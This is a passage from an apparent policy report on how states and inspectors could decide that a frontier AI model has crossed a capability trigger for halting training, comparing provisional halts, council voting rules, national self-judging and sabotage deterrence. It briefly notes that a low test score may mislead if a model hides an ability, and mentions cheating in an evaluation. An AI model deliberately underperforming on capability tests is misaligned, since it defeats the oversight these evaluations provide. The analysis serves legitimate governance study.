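3. By day 14, the deciding body considers the results, the objections and any other evidence, and confirms the halt or ends it.
4. If it reaches no decision, the developer can resume training.

If the deciding body simply follows the 400-task result and confirms the halt at 200 successes, the error rates depend on the pass mark in the first test.

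| Pass mark in the 40-task test | Provisional halt, true rate 45% | Confirmed false alarm, true rate 45% | Miss, true rate 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 17 | 68% | 1.7% | 6% |

With a mark of 20, confirmation removes nearly all the lasting false alarms but cannot catch a dangerous model that the first test missed. The mark for the first test should therefore be lower than if that test alone decided the outcome. A mark of 17 reduces the chance of a miss to 6%, and fewer than 2% of tests on a model with a true rate of 45% lead to a confirmed halt. A model with a true rate of 25%, far below the line, has about a 1% chance of a provisional halt.

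Provisional halts would burden developers whose models are just below the line. If a model stayed at 45% and inspectors tested it every 28 days, its developer would lose an average of nine or ten days per cycle to these halts, which would probably be intolerable. The agreement could let the result of the 400-task test stand until the developer substantially changed the model, though the inspectorate would then have to judge what counts as a substantial change.

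A provisional halt would also have helped with Sol and Astra. The rule could start a halt if any approved scoring method gave a result above the threshold, so 71 hours or 99.9% would have been enough. The deciding body would then have had two weeks to examine the cheating or compare the harnesses. It could still have released Sol for the reasons METR gave, but training would have stopped while it considered them.

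A low score can also be wrong, particularly if the model is hiding an ability. The agreement should therefore let the inspectorate's officer start a provisional halt based on other evidence, much as the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. Each new halt should require new evidence, so that a hostile officer cannot stop one developer indefinitely.

Delay is still a danger, because a state that wants its developer to resume only has to prevent a decision until day 14. The agreement could easily discourage a developer from withholding the model by pausing the count of days while it did so, which would lengthen the halt. A dispute inside the deciding body is harder to deal with, because if confirmation required the consent of both the United States and China, either could end a halt on its own developer by not voting.

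## Votes of member states

A council of states could vote on whether a model has reached the capability trigger. The voting rule determines whether one state can end a provisional halt by not voting. The main argument for a council is legitimacy. Governments are accountable for the income lost to a false alarm and for the people endangered by a missed trigger, so they have a better claim than testers to weigh these harms against each other. But they know less about AI tests, and they have developers, allies and rivals to consider when they vote.

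### The rules a council could use

| Rule | What a trigger finding needs | An institution that uses or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member votes yes | League of Nations Council, for most decisions |
| Consensus | No member objects, so silence is enough | World Trade Organization (WTO), for most decisions |
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes | UN General Assembly, for ordinary questions |
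| Two-thirds majority | At least two thirds of the votes | UN General Assembly, for important questions |
| Double majority | A majority of all members and a majority of the frontier states | Council of the European Union, which counts both states and population |
| Weighted votes | More than half of the votes, when some members have more votes than others | International Monetary Fund, where large economies have more votes |
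| Reverse consensus | Nothing more, unless every member rejects the finding | WTO, for rulings in trade disputes |

Negotiators would probably consider consensus first, because many organisations already use it. In *What Consensus?*, Gould (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* quotes the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes on the trade-off in setting a voting threshold. Requiring a larger share of the votes makes a decision harder to reach, but it also reduces the risk that the other members will outvote and exploit a state.

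### How the rule changes the odds

Take a council of five states and a model that has reached the trigger. If each state independently votes yes with probability 0.9, all five do so with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. A simple majority needs only three:

P(3 or more) = 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.99

With fifteen states, unanimity falls to 21%, while a simple majority succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

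If one of the five is the host state, where the model's developer is based, and it votes yes with probability 0.3, the chance of a unanimous yes vote falls to about 20%, but the chance of a majority is still about 96%.

In a separate calculation for false alarms, the model has not reached the trigger and each state wrongly votes yes with probability 0.1. A rival of the host might gain from a halt, so its probability rises to 0.5 in the last column of the table. The host and the rival, the only frontier states, have three votes each under weighted voting. The other states have one each, so a finding needs five of the nine votes.

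| Rule | Finding made, all states at 90% | Finding made, host at 30% | False alarm, all states at 10% | False alarm, rival at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 59% | 20% | 0.001% | 0.005% |
| Two-thirds (four votes) | 92% | 74% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Simple majority (three votes) | 99% | 96% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Double majority | 81% | 27% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Weighted votes | 98% | 91% | 1.5% | 6.4% |
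| Reverse consensus | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 41% | 67% |

Unanimity almost never produces a false alarm, but it misses four out of five dangerous models when the host state resists. Reverse consensus is prone to false alarms, because one mistaken or hostile vote is enough to uphold a false finding. If each of fifteen states had an independent 10% chance of casting such a vote, a false finding would stand 79% of the time.

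The double majority performs almost as badly as unanimity when the host resists. With only two frontier states, a majority of them requires both, so each has a veto. If a third state developed frontier models, two of the three could outvote the other.

If votes were weighted by computing capacity, the United States would have about 75% of them by Miailhe's estimate and could make or block any finding alone. The International Monetary Fund has a milder version of this problem, because some of its decisions need 85% of the votes and the United States is the only member with enough to block them alone.

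Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity only if doubtful states stay silent. If half of the states that would have voted no stay silent instead, the first figure rises from 59% to 77%. A host with a lot to lose would probably object.

### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

The high figures for a simple majority illustrate a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. An odd number *n* of people vote on a question that has one correct answer. Each is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

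P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

This probability rises toward 1 as *n* grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five, about 79% in a group of 15 and about 98% in a group of 101.

One condition of the jury theorem is that the question has a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. This condition fits a trigger finding quite well, because the council's decision does not change whether a model can do a task. It fits less well if states also vote on how much risk to accept, because they may then disagree without any of them being mistaken.

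A council of states would violate the other conditions. A host that votes yes only 30% of the time when the trigger has been reached does worse than chance. The members are also unlikely to be equally good judges. If three states are each right 95% of the time, their majority is right 99.3% of the time. Adding two states that vote at random reduces this to 96.1%.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops one state from copying another's vote, but states that read the same misleading report will still make the same mistake. Shared causes usually make errors cluster, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Such causes are likely with AI tests because rewording the prompts can significantly alter a model's results, as Scholefield and colleagues note. One tester's poor choice of prompts could mislead the whole council.

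For example, suppose that all five states rely on one report, which points to the correct answer 92% of the time. Each state votes correctly with probability 0.97 when the report is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. Every state is still right about 90% of the time, as in the first calculation, but the majority is now right only 92% of the time instead of 99%. A council of fifteen would do no better, because a wrong report would mislead most of its members too. Adding a second test by a different institute would improve the decision more than adding ten members.

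Shared evidence also makes unanimity easier to reach. In the same example, all five states vote correctly 79% of the time, compared with 59% without shared evidence, because they tend to be right together. The reason to use a majority rule is therefore less to average out honest mistakes than to outvote a member with an interest in the result.

Alliances can undo that advantage. If one ally always copies the host, which votes yes 30% of the time, a simple-majority vote passes 81% of the time rather than 96%. With two such allies, the host controls three of the five votes, and the vote passes only 30% of the time. Drafters who choose a majority rule to prevent vetoes would have to check whether any frontier state has enough reliable allies to block a vote.

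### Veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Change becomes harder when there are more veto players or when they disagree more. If a veto player is a group, its decisions are harder to predict when its members are divided, as when a government's security and trade ministries disagree about a halt.

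The number of veto players matters less than their preferences. Suppose every state sees the same evidence, but the United States would accept a halt only if the probability that the trigger has been reached is at least 60%, and China only if it is at least 50%. If both have a veto, a halt requires a probability of at least 60%. Adding a third veto player that requires 55% changes nothing, since any evidence that satisfies the United States would also satisfy the new player. Tsebelis calls this absorption. A new veto player that requires 80% would raise the threshold for a halt to 80%.

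A veto favours the status quo, so once training has stopped, requiring the same states' agreement to restart it would make the halt more likely to continue.

A majority rule removes a frontier state's formal veto, but the state can still block a decision in practice through its data centres. Even a state without a council seat can do this.

### The dispute over outvoting a frontier state

Supporters of a majority rule argue that a state with a veto will use it when its own developer has built a dangerous model, which is when a halt matters most. Supporters of a veto reply that no frontier state will sign an agreement that lets others shut down its leading industry, or obey it after signing. The US–China council in the MIRI draft reflects the second argument.

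Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, give the second argument a mathematical form. In their model, states vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if everyone takes part, and nobody can force a state to comply. Each action brings every state a benefit *B*. Its cost is below *B* for some states and above *B* for others, and a state does not know in advance which group it will be in. An outvoted state with a high cost *H* avoids a net loss of *H* − *B* by ignoring the vote, but then cooperation ends for good. It complies only if

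*H* − *B* ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × *U*,

where *U* is the average net benefit that a state expects from each future decision, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values the next decision relative to the current one. Unanimity does not need this condition to hold, since no state ever has to act against its will.

Suppose five states each gain *B* = 1 from a halt. A state that favours the halt loses 0.5 from it, a state that opposes it loses 1.7, and each state favours it with probability 0.9. Under a simple majority, *U* is about 0.38, so an outvoted state complies if δ is at least 0.65. If opponents lose 3 instead of 1.7, even the best majority rule requires a δ of at least 0.87.

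The value of δ falls when governments are unstable or when decisions are rare. A government that discounts the future by 10% a year has a δ of 0.9 if the council takes one such decision a year, but only about 0.81 if it takes one every two years. At the lower value, the government would obey the halt that harms it less and defy the one that harms it more. Halts would be rare, so the prospect of future cooperation may be a weak reason to accept a damaging defeat.

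Requiring a larger majority, such as four votes instead of three, makes states lose less often, but a state that does lose has just as much to gain by refusing to comply. Maggi and Morelli find that the best self-enforcing rule is either unanimity or the majority that states would choose if they could enforce it, never something in between.

They also show that it can be best to require unanimity for high-stakes issues and a majority for technical ones, as the European Union does. If a halt automatically follows a trigger finding, the finding has the same stakes as the halt, even though drafters might be tempted to classify it as technical. The distinction would then allow majority votes only on decisions such as replacing leaked tasks or scheduling tests.

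As the model assumes, a halt needs almost every frontier state. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. But unlike the states in the model, the United States and China already know that they are likely to be the host, so they have more reason to resist a majority rule. They also have conflicting interests. In the model, a majority rule is harder to sustain when states want the same thing less often, because they have less to lose if cooperation ends.

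The other members could make defeat easier for an outvoted host to accept by compensating it for idle data centres. Maggi and Morelli find that such payments make majority rule workable in more cases. But the promise of payment must be credible, and a state that privately supports a halt may vote no in the hope of being paid.

Another concession is the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those with majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity. They see such clauses as insurance for weaker states. In a halt agreement, a powerful host could use the same clause to leave and resume training, so the halt would have to continue to bind it during a notice period.

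Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, conclude that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory, mainly because it is hard to combine efficient decisions with protection for each member. They favour quadratic voting in theory, in which a member can buy extra votes at a rapidly rising price. Quadratic voting measures how strongly states care about a result, so it is a poor way to establish what a model can do.

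### Keeping the host out of the vote

Recusal removes the most obvious conflict of interest by requiring a state to step aside from a case in which it has a stake. If there are five states and the host votes yes 30% of the time and the others 90%, the host's recusal raises the chance of a unanimous finding from 20% to 66%. Under a simple majority, the chance of a finding falls slightly, from 96% to 95%, because it then needs three votes of four instead of three of five. Recusal therefore matters most where states have vetoes, but a frontier state is also least likely to accept it there.

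If the host state is recused, it would seem fair to recuse its rival too. A council of five could still decide with its three remaining members. In a council of two, recusing only the host would let its rival decide alone, and recusing both would leave nobody to vote.

The agreement must also define which country counts as the host. A company may have its headquarters in one country, train the model in a second and rely on investors from a third. If all three must abstain, the developer's choice of data centre could change the result of the vote. The other two may vote to protect their own interests if only one must abstain.

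The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has a recusal rule for challenge inspections, which a state can request if it suspects another of breaking the convention. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Executive Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accusing state nor the accused may take part in that decision, though both may join the review of the inspectors' report.

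### Making states vote against a finding

The same article reverses the usual burden by letting the inspection go ahead unless three quarters of all the council's members vote against it within 12 hours. The council has 41 members, so 31 of the 39 that may vote must object to stop it. A state that stays away in effect supports the inspection, and stalling does not prevent it. However, the procedure has had little practical testing, since no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

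The WTO adopts a dispute panel's report unless every member present at the meeting objects, according to Japan's trade ministry, METI. Adoption is almost automatic because the winning side would also have to object to block it.

Under either procedure, the council reviews a request or ruling made by somebody else. The same condition is essential for a trigger finding, because a state that could propose a finding and sustain it with its own vote could halt a rival at will. If an inspectorate must first certify the result, and wrongly does so in 5% of cases, the 67% false-alarm rate in the table applies only to those cases, and the overall rate is about 3%.

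A reversed supermajority, under which a certified finding stands unless four of five votes reject it, is safer. A correct finding then stands more than 99% of the time, even when the host resists. A false finding stands 20% of the time if the rival backs it half the time, so the overall false-alarm rate with the same inspectorate is about 1%. These figures assume that the states judge the evidence for themselves. If they trust the inspectors instead, the false-alarm rate rises towards 5%.

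The WTO also shows how a state can escape reverse consensus. Adoption is automatic only if nobody appeals, and appeals go to an Appellate Body whose members the WTO appoints by ordinary consensus. The United States has refused to agree to any appointments, and all seven seats are now vacant. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States blocked the process for the 95th time and appealed a ruling against its own tax credits to the empty body. According to IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, other losing states have also generally appealed "into the void", which leaves their disputes unresolved. The European Union's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026) dates the end of guaranteed binding decisions to 11 December 2019.

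A halt agreement would need reversed voting at every step that one state could otherwise block, including appointments and the budget. Officials could stay in office until their successors take over, and the halt could continue during an appeal. Any appeal not heard within, say, 30 days would fail.

### Deadlines and recall

A deadline with a fixed default prevents endless discussion, but the side the default favours can still gain by stalling. Quorum rules can make stalling easier. If four of five members must attend, two allies can prevent a vote by staying away. Counting absent members as present would stop this, and so would letting the council decide after 24 hours with whichever members attend.

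Delegation with a right of recall would leave the finding to the inspectorate and let the council cancel it. This would be faster, because diplomats would have to act only when they object. The inspectorate's independence would depend on the votes needed for recall. A rule that let any one state cancel a finding would give each state a veto, while a rule that required every state to agree would be reverse consensus. If recall required four votes of five and the host's vote did not count, all four other states would have to agree.

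States could also leave the finding in place and remove the officer who signed it. That would not restart training, but an officer who could lose the job after an unpopular decision might hesitate to sign. A single term would protect the officer better if only a very large majority could end it early.

### Five states and the 40-task result

In the running example, the rival's institute scored the model above the required success rate of 50%, while the developer and the host state's institute scored it just below. Suppose the agreement requires states to vote yes if they think there is at least a 40% chance that the model meets that rate. Three other states, A, B and C, sit on the council with the host and the rival, and all five interpret the results in the same ways as the panel's experts did.

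| State | Tests it trusts | Estimated probability | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Developer's and host's | 25% | No |
| A | Developer's and host's | 25% | No |
| B | All three | 50% | Yes |
| C | Rival's only | 83% | Yes |
| Rival | Rival's only | 83% | Yes |

The council votes three to two that the model has reached the trigger. The finding passes under a simple majority but fails under a double majority, because the host is one of the two frontier states.

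The simple majority depends on B's vote. If the host convinces B that the rival's testers gave forbidden hints, B's estimate falls to 25% and the finding fails. The host could also threaten B's exports. A secret ballot would make such threats less effective because the host could not tell how B had voted, but it would also hide the vote from B's own citizens.

Before the vote, the council could ask the inspectorate for the 160-task retest described earlier, which put the probability at about 96% with the rival's tools. If the agreement counts any available tools, A, B and C would all have reason to vote yes. If they do, the simple majority grows to four to one, but the host can still block the finding under a double majority. Better evidence changes the result only if the states with the deciding votes are willing to follow it. The host would find it harder to dismiss a four-to-one finding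 as its rival's manoeuvre, but the halt would still depend on the host's willingness to stop its own developer.

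## Separate national determinations

Under separate national determinations, each state decides for itself whether a model has reached the capability trigger and acts on its own finding. The agreement defines the trigger but names no common body to make that decision, so there is no council vote.

A state can act on its finding in three ways:

1. It can halt its own developers. The state can test the model freely, but it also bears most of the cost of a false alarm, which tempts it towards misses.
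2. It can declare itself free of the agreement, for example because it believes that a rival has reached the trigger and carried on training. A false alarm then leads to more training, since both states are likely to resume.
3. It can act against another state's project, through sanctions, sabotage or force. It may never have tested the model, and the other state bears the immediate cost of a mistake.

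### Self-judging clauses

A treaty clause is self-judging if it leaves each state to decide whether the clause's condition holds. The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which is now part of WTO law. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations".

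The United States has long argued that nobody else may review a state's claim that its security justifies a trade restriction. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought over Russia's limits on goods crossing its territory. The panel held that a state may judge what is necessary, but that a panel may check whether an emergency exists. The state must also act in good faith, as treaty law requires of every party, by naming its security interests and choosing measures that could plausibly protect them. Russia met this low standard and won. In 2022 other panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no emergency of the required kind. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals, so those rulings did not take effect.

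The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Djibouti v. France* (2008). France had refused to hand over a judicial file, relying on a clause that let it refuse if it considered its essential interests at risk. The court accepted the refusal but held that France had broken a separate duty to give reasons.

Arms control treaties use self-judging withdrawal clauses. A party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia had no tribunal where it could contest the decision. North Korea built nuclear weapons even though, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate.

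Article XV of the MIRI draft uses the "supreme interests" wording, with a notice period. A state might also invoke the general rule that a fundamental change of circumstances can end a treaty. Finke thinks this rule might apply if a non-member state gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the agreement's members. The rule is harder to use than a clause that depends on the state's own decision, because it has objective conditions.

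The wording of a capability trigger determines how much a court could review. If a state must halt when "it considers" that a model has reached the trigger, a court could check little beyond honesty and plausibility. If the state must halt when an agreed test gives 20 or more successes, a court could check the score. Good faith would prevent a government from denying that the trigger had been reached after its own institute counted 23 successes, but it probably wouldn't prevent the government from choosing tools that produce a count of 19.

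### The case for national control

A government that decides alone can stop its own developer on the day its institute reports a worrying result. It does not have to convene a council or persuade a rival, and no other state can veto its decision. It can also halt a model that most states would have let continue.

A state that makes its own determination can also use secret intelligence. Scher and colleagues describe the "third party rule", under which a service that receives intelligence from a partner may not pass it on without the partner's permission. An international inspectorate might therefore never see an intercepted message about what a model did in testing. They also expect the United States and China to insist on verifying through their own analysis, even if a shared technical body exists.

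The third argument is accountability, which also favours a council of states over testers. It is stronger for separate national determinations, because a government that decides alone cannot tell its voters that other states outvoted it. The argument is weaker for China, which has no competitive national elections, and for people in other countries who bear the risk but have no vote in either frontier state.

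An agreement that lets each state decide for itself whether a trigger has been reached is also the easiest to sign. The Trump administration has said that it will not cede authority over AI to international bodies, and such an agreement would not require it to. Finke adds that governments may quickly change their assessment of AI, and that a state with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to violate it.

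### The case against it

A government that declares that its own leading developer has reached the trigger may give up its country's lead. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) models the incentives as a game between two states. In one version, each state gets 3 units if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

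Let *x* be the probability that the rival halts. A state's expected payoff is 3*x* if it halts and 3*x* + (1 − *x*) if it continues. Continuing is therefore better unless the rival is certain to halt, and a state can't be certain of that when each makes its own finding.

The same paper argues that holding back also makes a rival less likely to race. In the game above, suppose the rival would have a 20% chance of halting if the state continued. The state does better to halt if doing so raises that chance above 47%. A government could rationally halt first, but only if it expected its example to make the rival much more likely to halt.

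Whaling shows what can happen when a state judges its own industry. The 1946 whaling convention lets each government license its nationals to kill whales for scientific research. Under one Japanese programme, whalers killed about 3,600 minke whales from 2005 onwards, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from it. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that a state's own view could not settle whether such killing was for research, and ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

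Even unbiased governments would often disagree. Suppose two honest institutes independently give the same model the 40-task test, with a pass mark of 20. They would reach opposite findings 43% of the time if the model's true success rate is 45%, 49% of the time if it is 50%, and 34% of the time if it is 55%. With 400 tasks and a pass mark of 200, they would disagree about 5% of the time at a true rate of 45%.

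### Deterrence by sabotage

If a state finds that its own developer hasn't reached the trigger and lets the work continue, a rival that finds otherwise may try to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrence system it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance. The state's options escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Fear of these attacks is meant to keep every state from making a bid for superintelligence.

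MAIM does not require states to agree that a trigger has been reached. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that states would disrupt a project whenever they perceived it as an imminent threat. The most easily alarmed state therefore sets the standard for everyone. If each of four rivals has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a project is dangerous, the chance that at least one attacks is about 19%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

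In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work if the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The three figures are personal judgments, and a modest change in each would change the result substantially.

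Critics have concentrated on the red line, the point at which a rival would attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests a red line that is also a capability trigger, which is crossed when a developer trains a model that reaches a set level of cyber ability. Rivals must be able to monitor a red line, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that a foreign government could monitor this kind. Better tools can raise a model's abilities after training, and developers can advance in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack.

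Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to gain the right to inspect each other's projects by threatening sabotage. MIRI considers this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Minor sabotage could also warn a rival that it was getting close to the line. Both points support deterrence in general, but they give less support to a capability-triggered halt, because the developer needs to know which ability requires it to stop and a rival needs to know that the developer has reached it.

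Sabotage may also fail to stop the project, because developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is still useful, because the rival has to spend money on defence instead of research.

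A false alarm could lead to nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* describes a state that wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced model in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun hiding its work, and fires missiles at the building. Better computer security could make such a strike more likely, since it would rule out covert sabotage and leave missiles as the main option.

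A mistaken cyberattack would do less harm but might be hard to correct. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* disputes the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from Wildeford and Delaney that a victim of sabotage may not know who attacked it, and reply that the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can identify the attacker. But a victim that can't identify its attacker doesn't know whom to reassure, so the attacks could continue.

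Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the danger but blame it on the race to superintelligence, which they think would tempt states into sabotage anyway. They propose inspections and continuing talks to reduce the danger. This is a fair defence of their proposals as a way to manage a race, but a weaker argument for writing a right of sabotage into a treaty, since a state could cite that right to justify an attack it might otherwise have avoided.

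### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows a party to take "protective actions" where there is "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. MIRI describes an escalation from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. The article also permits military attacks on AI hardware. Any such action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The acting state must publish its target and its conditions for stopping, but may delay publication if security requires it.

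This clause requires credible evidence, not merely a state's belief that it has some, so it is not self-judging. But the draft provides no court to apply the test. The Executive Council reviews each action only after it has begun, and the United States or China could presumably block a ruling against its own attack. In practice, each would decide for itself whether its evidence was credible.

Under Article XII, the other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the article's conditions. A state that had lost a data centre to a false alarm would argue that the evidence was never credible, so the promise did not apply. The article is most likely to keep the peace when the attacker is right and the target admits it, but the two are unlikely to occur together.

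Scher and colleagues give several precedents, including Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a precedent for a false alarm. The American and British governments relied on secret intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles, but by then it was too late for a review to prevent the war.

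The draft's compute cap makes some mistakes less likely, because satellites or informants might reveal a large undeclared data centre. If an agreement relied on a capability trigger alone, the evidence to justify an attack would have to include test results or reports from inside the developer.

The legal basis is also uncertain. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. Parties could agree to accept protective actions, but a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that has not joined it.

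The authors reply that states would act in their own defence whatever a treaty said. They think stating the conditions openly strengthens deterrence and makes abuse easier to recognise.

### Keys to each other's data centres

With suitable hardware, a state could enforce its finding without attacking anyone. Finke describes schemes in which states hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. He assumes for his own analysis that no such hardware exists. Scher and colleagues leave it out of their draft but suggest two versions that states could add:

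- Mutual killswitches inside chip clusters would let the United States or China permanently shut off the other's chips.
- Hardware locks would make new chips stop working unless several states kept approving their licences.

With a killswitch, the chips keep running until a state decides to act, whereas with a licence they stop if one of the required states does nothing, so a state could halt its rival's chips just by failing to reply. A licence would therefore suit a state that fears a trigger will be missed, but it would also give any state that wanted a concession on trade or Taiwan an easy way to apply pressure.

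A false alarm would also be easier to reverse if a licence had lapsed, because the state could renew its approval and the chips would start again. After a mistaken use of the killswitch, the owner would have to replace the chips. Either lock would stop everything running on the chips, including existing models that hospitals and businesses might depend on, unless the hardware could block only training.

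If the United States and China could each lock the other's chips, China could shut down five times as much computing capacity as the United States could, based on Miailhe's figures. If one false alarm led both countries to do so, about 90% of world capacity would stop.

If each key could stop training for only 14 days, a false alarm would be about as disruptive as a provisional halt. But the hardware might not be secure enough. Scher and colleagues warn that chip owners could probably bypass remote monitoring based on current technology, and a lock with similar flaws might fail against the state that most needed stopping. The lock would also have no effect on chips that a state had hidden.

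### The 40-task result in two capitals

In the running example, the pass mark is 20 successes in 40. The home state's institute counts 19 and the rival's counts 23. If each government relies on its own institute, the home state finds that the model has not reached the trigger and lets training continue, while the rival finds that the model has reached it. By the method used for the panel, the probability that the model's true success rate is at least 50% is 38% based on the home state's count and 83% based on the rival's.

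The rival must then decide whether 83% is enough to act on. As in the panel's calculation, *p* is that probability and *M* the harm from a miss. Let *C* be the harm that the rival's action would cause, and *e* the share of *M* that it would prevent. Unlike the cost of a mistaken halt, *C* arises even if the finding is correct, since a missile strike could start a war either way. Acting does less harm than waiting when

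*p* > *C* / (*eM*).

The table uses invented figures, with the harm from a mistaken halt as the unit and a miss nine times as harmful.

| Rival's action | Harm it causes | Share of the miss it prevents | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a chip licence | 1 | 90% | 12% |
| Covert cyberattack | 1 | 30% | 37% |
| Missile strike | 6.5 | 80% | 90% |

On these figures, the rival would withhold the licence if it could and otherwise launch the cyberattack, but it would not fire missiles. Two more successes in its own test would have raised its estimate to 94%, enough for a missile strike, and chance alone typically shifts the number of successes in a 40-task test by about three. No amount of evidence would justify a strike that caused more than 7.2 units of harm.

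The home state let the rival's institute test the model, and the result gave the rival grounds for sabotage. The home state would therefore have good reason to refuse the next test, and the rival would then have to rely on spies.

More testing might not bring the two governments' estimates closer. The inspectorate's 160-task retest gave a probability of about 17% with the developer's tools and 96% with the rival's. If the agreement does not specify whose tools count, the home state can cite the lower figure and the rival the higher one, both in good faith. The gap would then grow from 45 percentage points to 79, and the rival's estimate would be high enough for a missile strike.

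## Linking developers, national institutes and an international body

In the last example, two governments tested the same model, each relying on its own institute. A layered determination combines such results. The developer tests its model and reports the results, a national AI institute runs its own tests to check the report, and an international body makes or confirms the finding that the trigger has been reached. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would merge the last two layers into a network of institutes.

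The developer and national layers already exist in part, but nobody has built the international one. AI companies made formal findings about their own models in 2026, and the British institute tested some of those models before release.

### What each layer knows and can withhold

The developer sees a worrying result first, sometimes in a half-trained model. It knows how the model was trained and can test it without safeguards for as long as it wants. But it can also withhold saved copies of the model, test with weak tools or delay the decisive test. Even an honest developer may underestimate its model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, treats the result of one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do.

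A national institute can compare models from several developers and may have classified information about weapons or hacking, but its access limits what it can learn about any particular model. It may also have a good reason to withhold its results. For example, if a model finds flaws in software that the institute's government uses, the government will want to fix them before telling anyone else.

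The international body knows the least about the model, but it can compare all the reports and notice if one tester used better tools or allowed longer attempts. It has no developer of its own to protect, though its member states may press it to delay a declaration.

### A budget in days

The timeline below is illustrative. Day 0 is the day the developer first sees a worrying result. In the first version, each layer waits for the one before it. In the second, the developer warns the institute and gives it access on day 1, so the two test at the same time.

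| Step | Who acts | Days needed | Done by, in sequence | Done by, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the other two layers | Developer | 1 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Finish tests and send the report | Developer | 7 | Day 8 | Day 8 |
| Set up access | Institute | 2 | Day 10 | Day 3 |
| Test the model | Institute | 7 | Day 17 | Day 10 |
| Compare reports and hear the developer | International body | 3 | Day 20 | Day 13 |
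| Make the finding | International body | 1 | Day 21 | Day 14 |
| Stop training | Developer | 1 | Day 22 | Day 15 |

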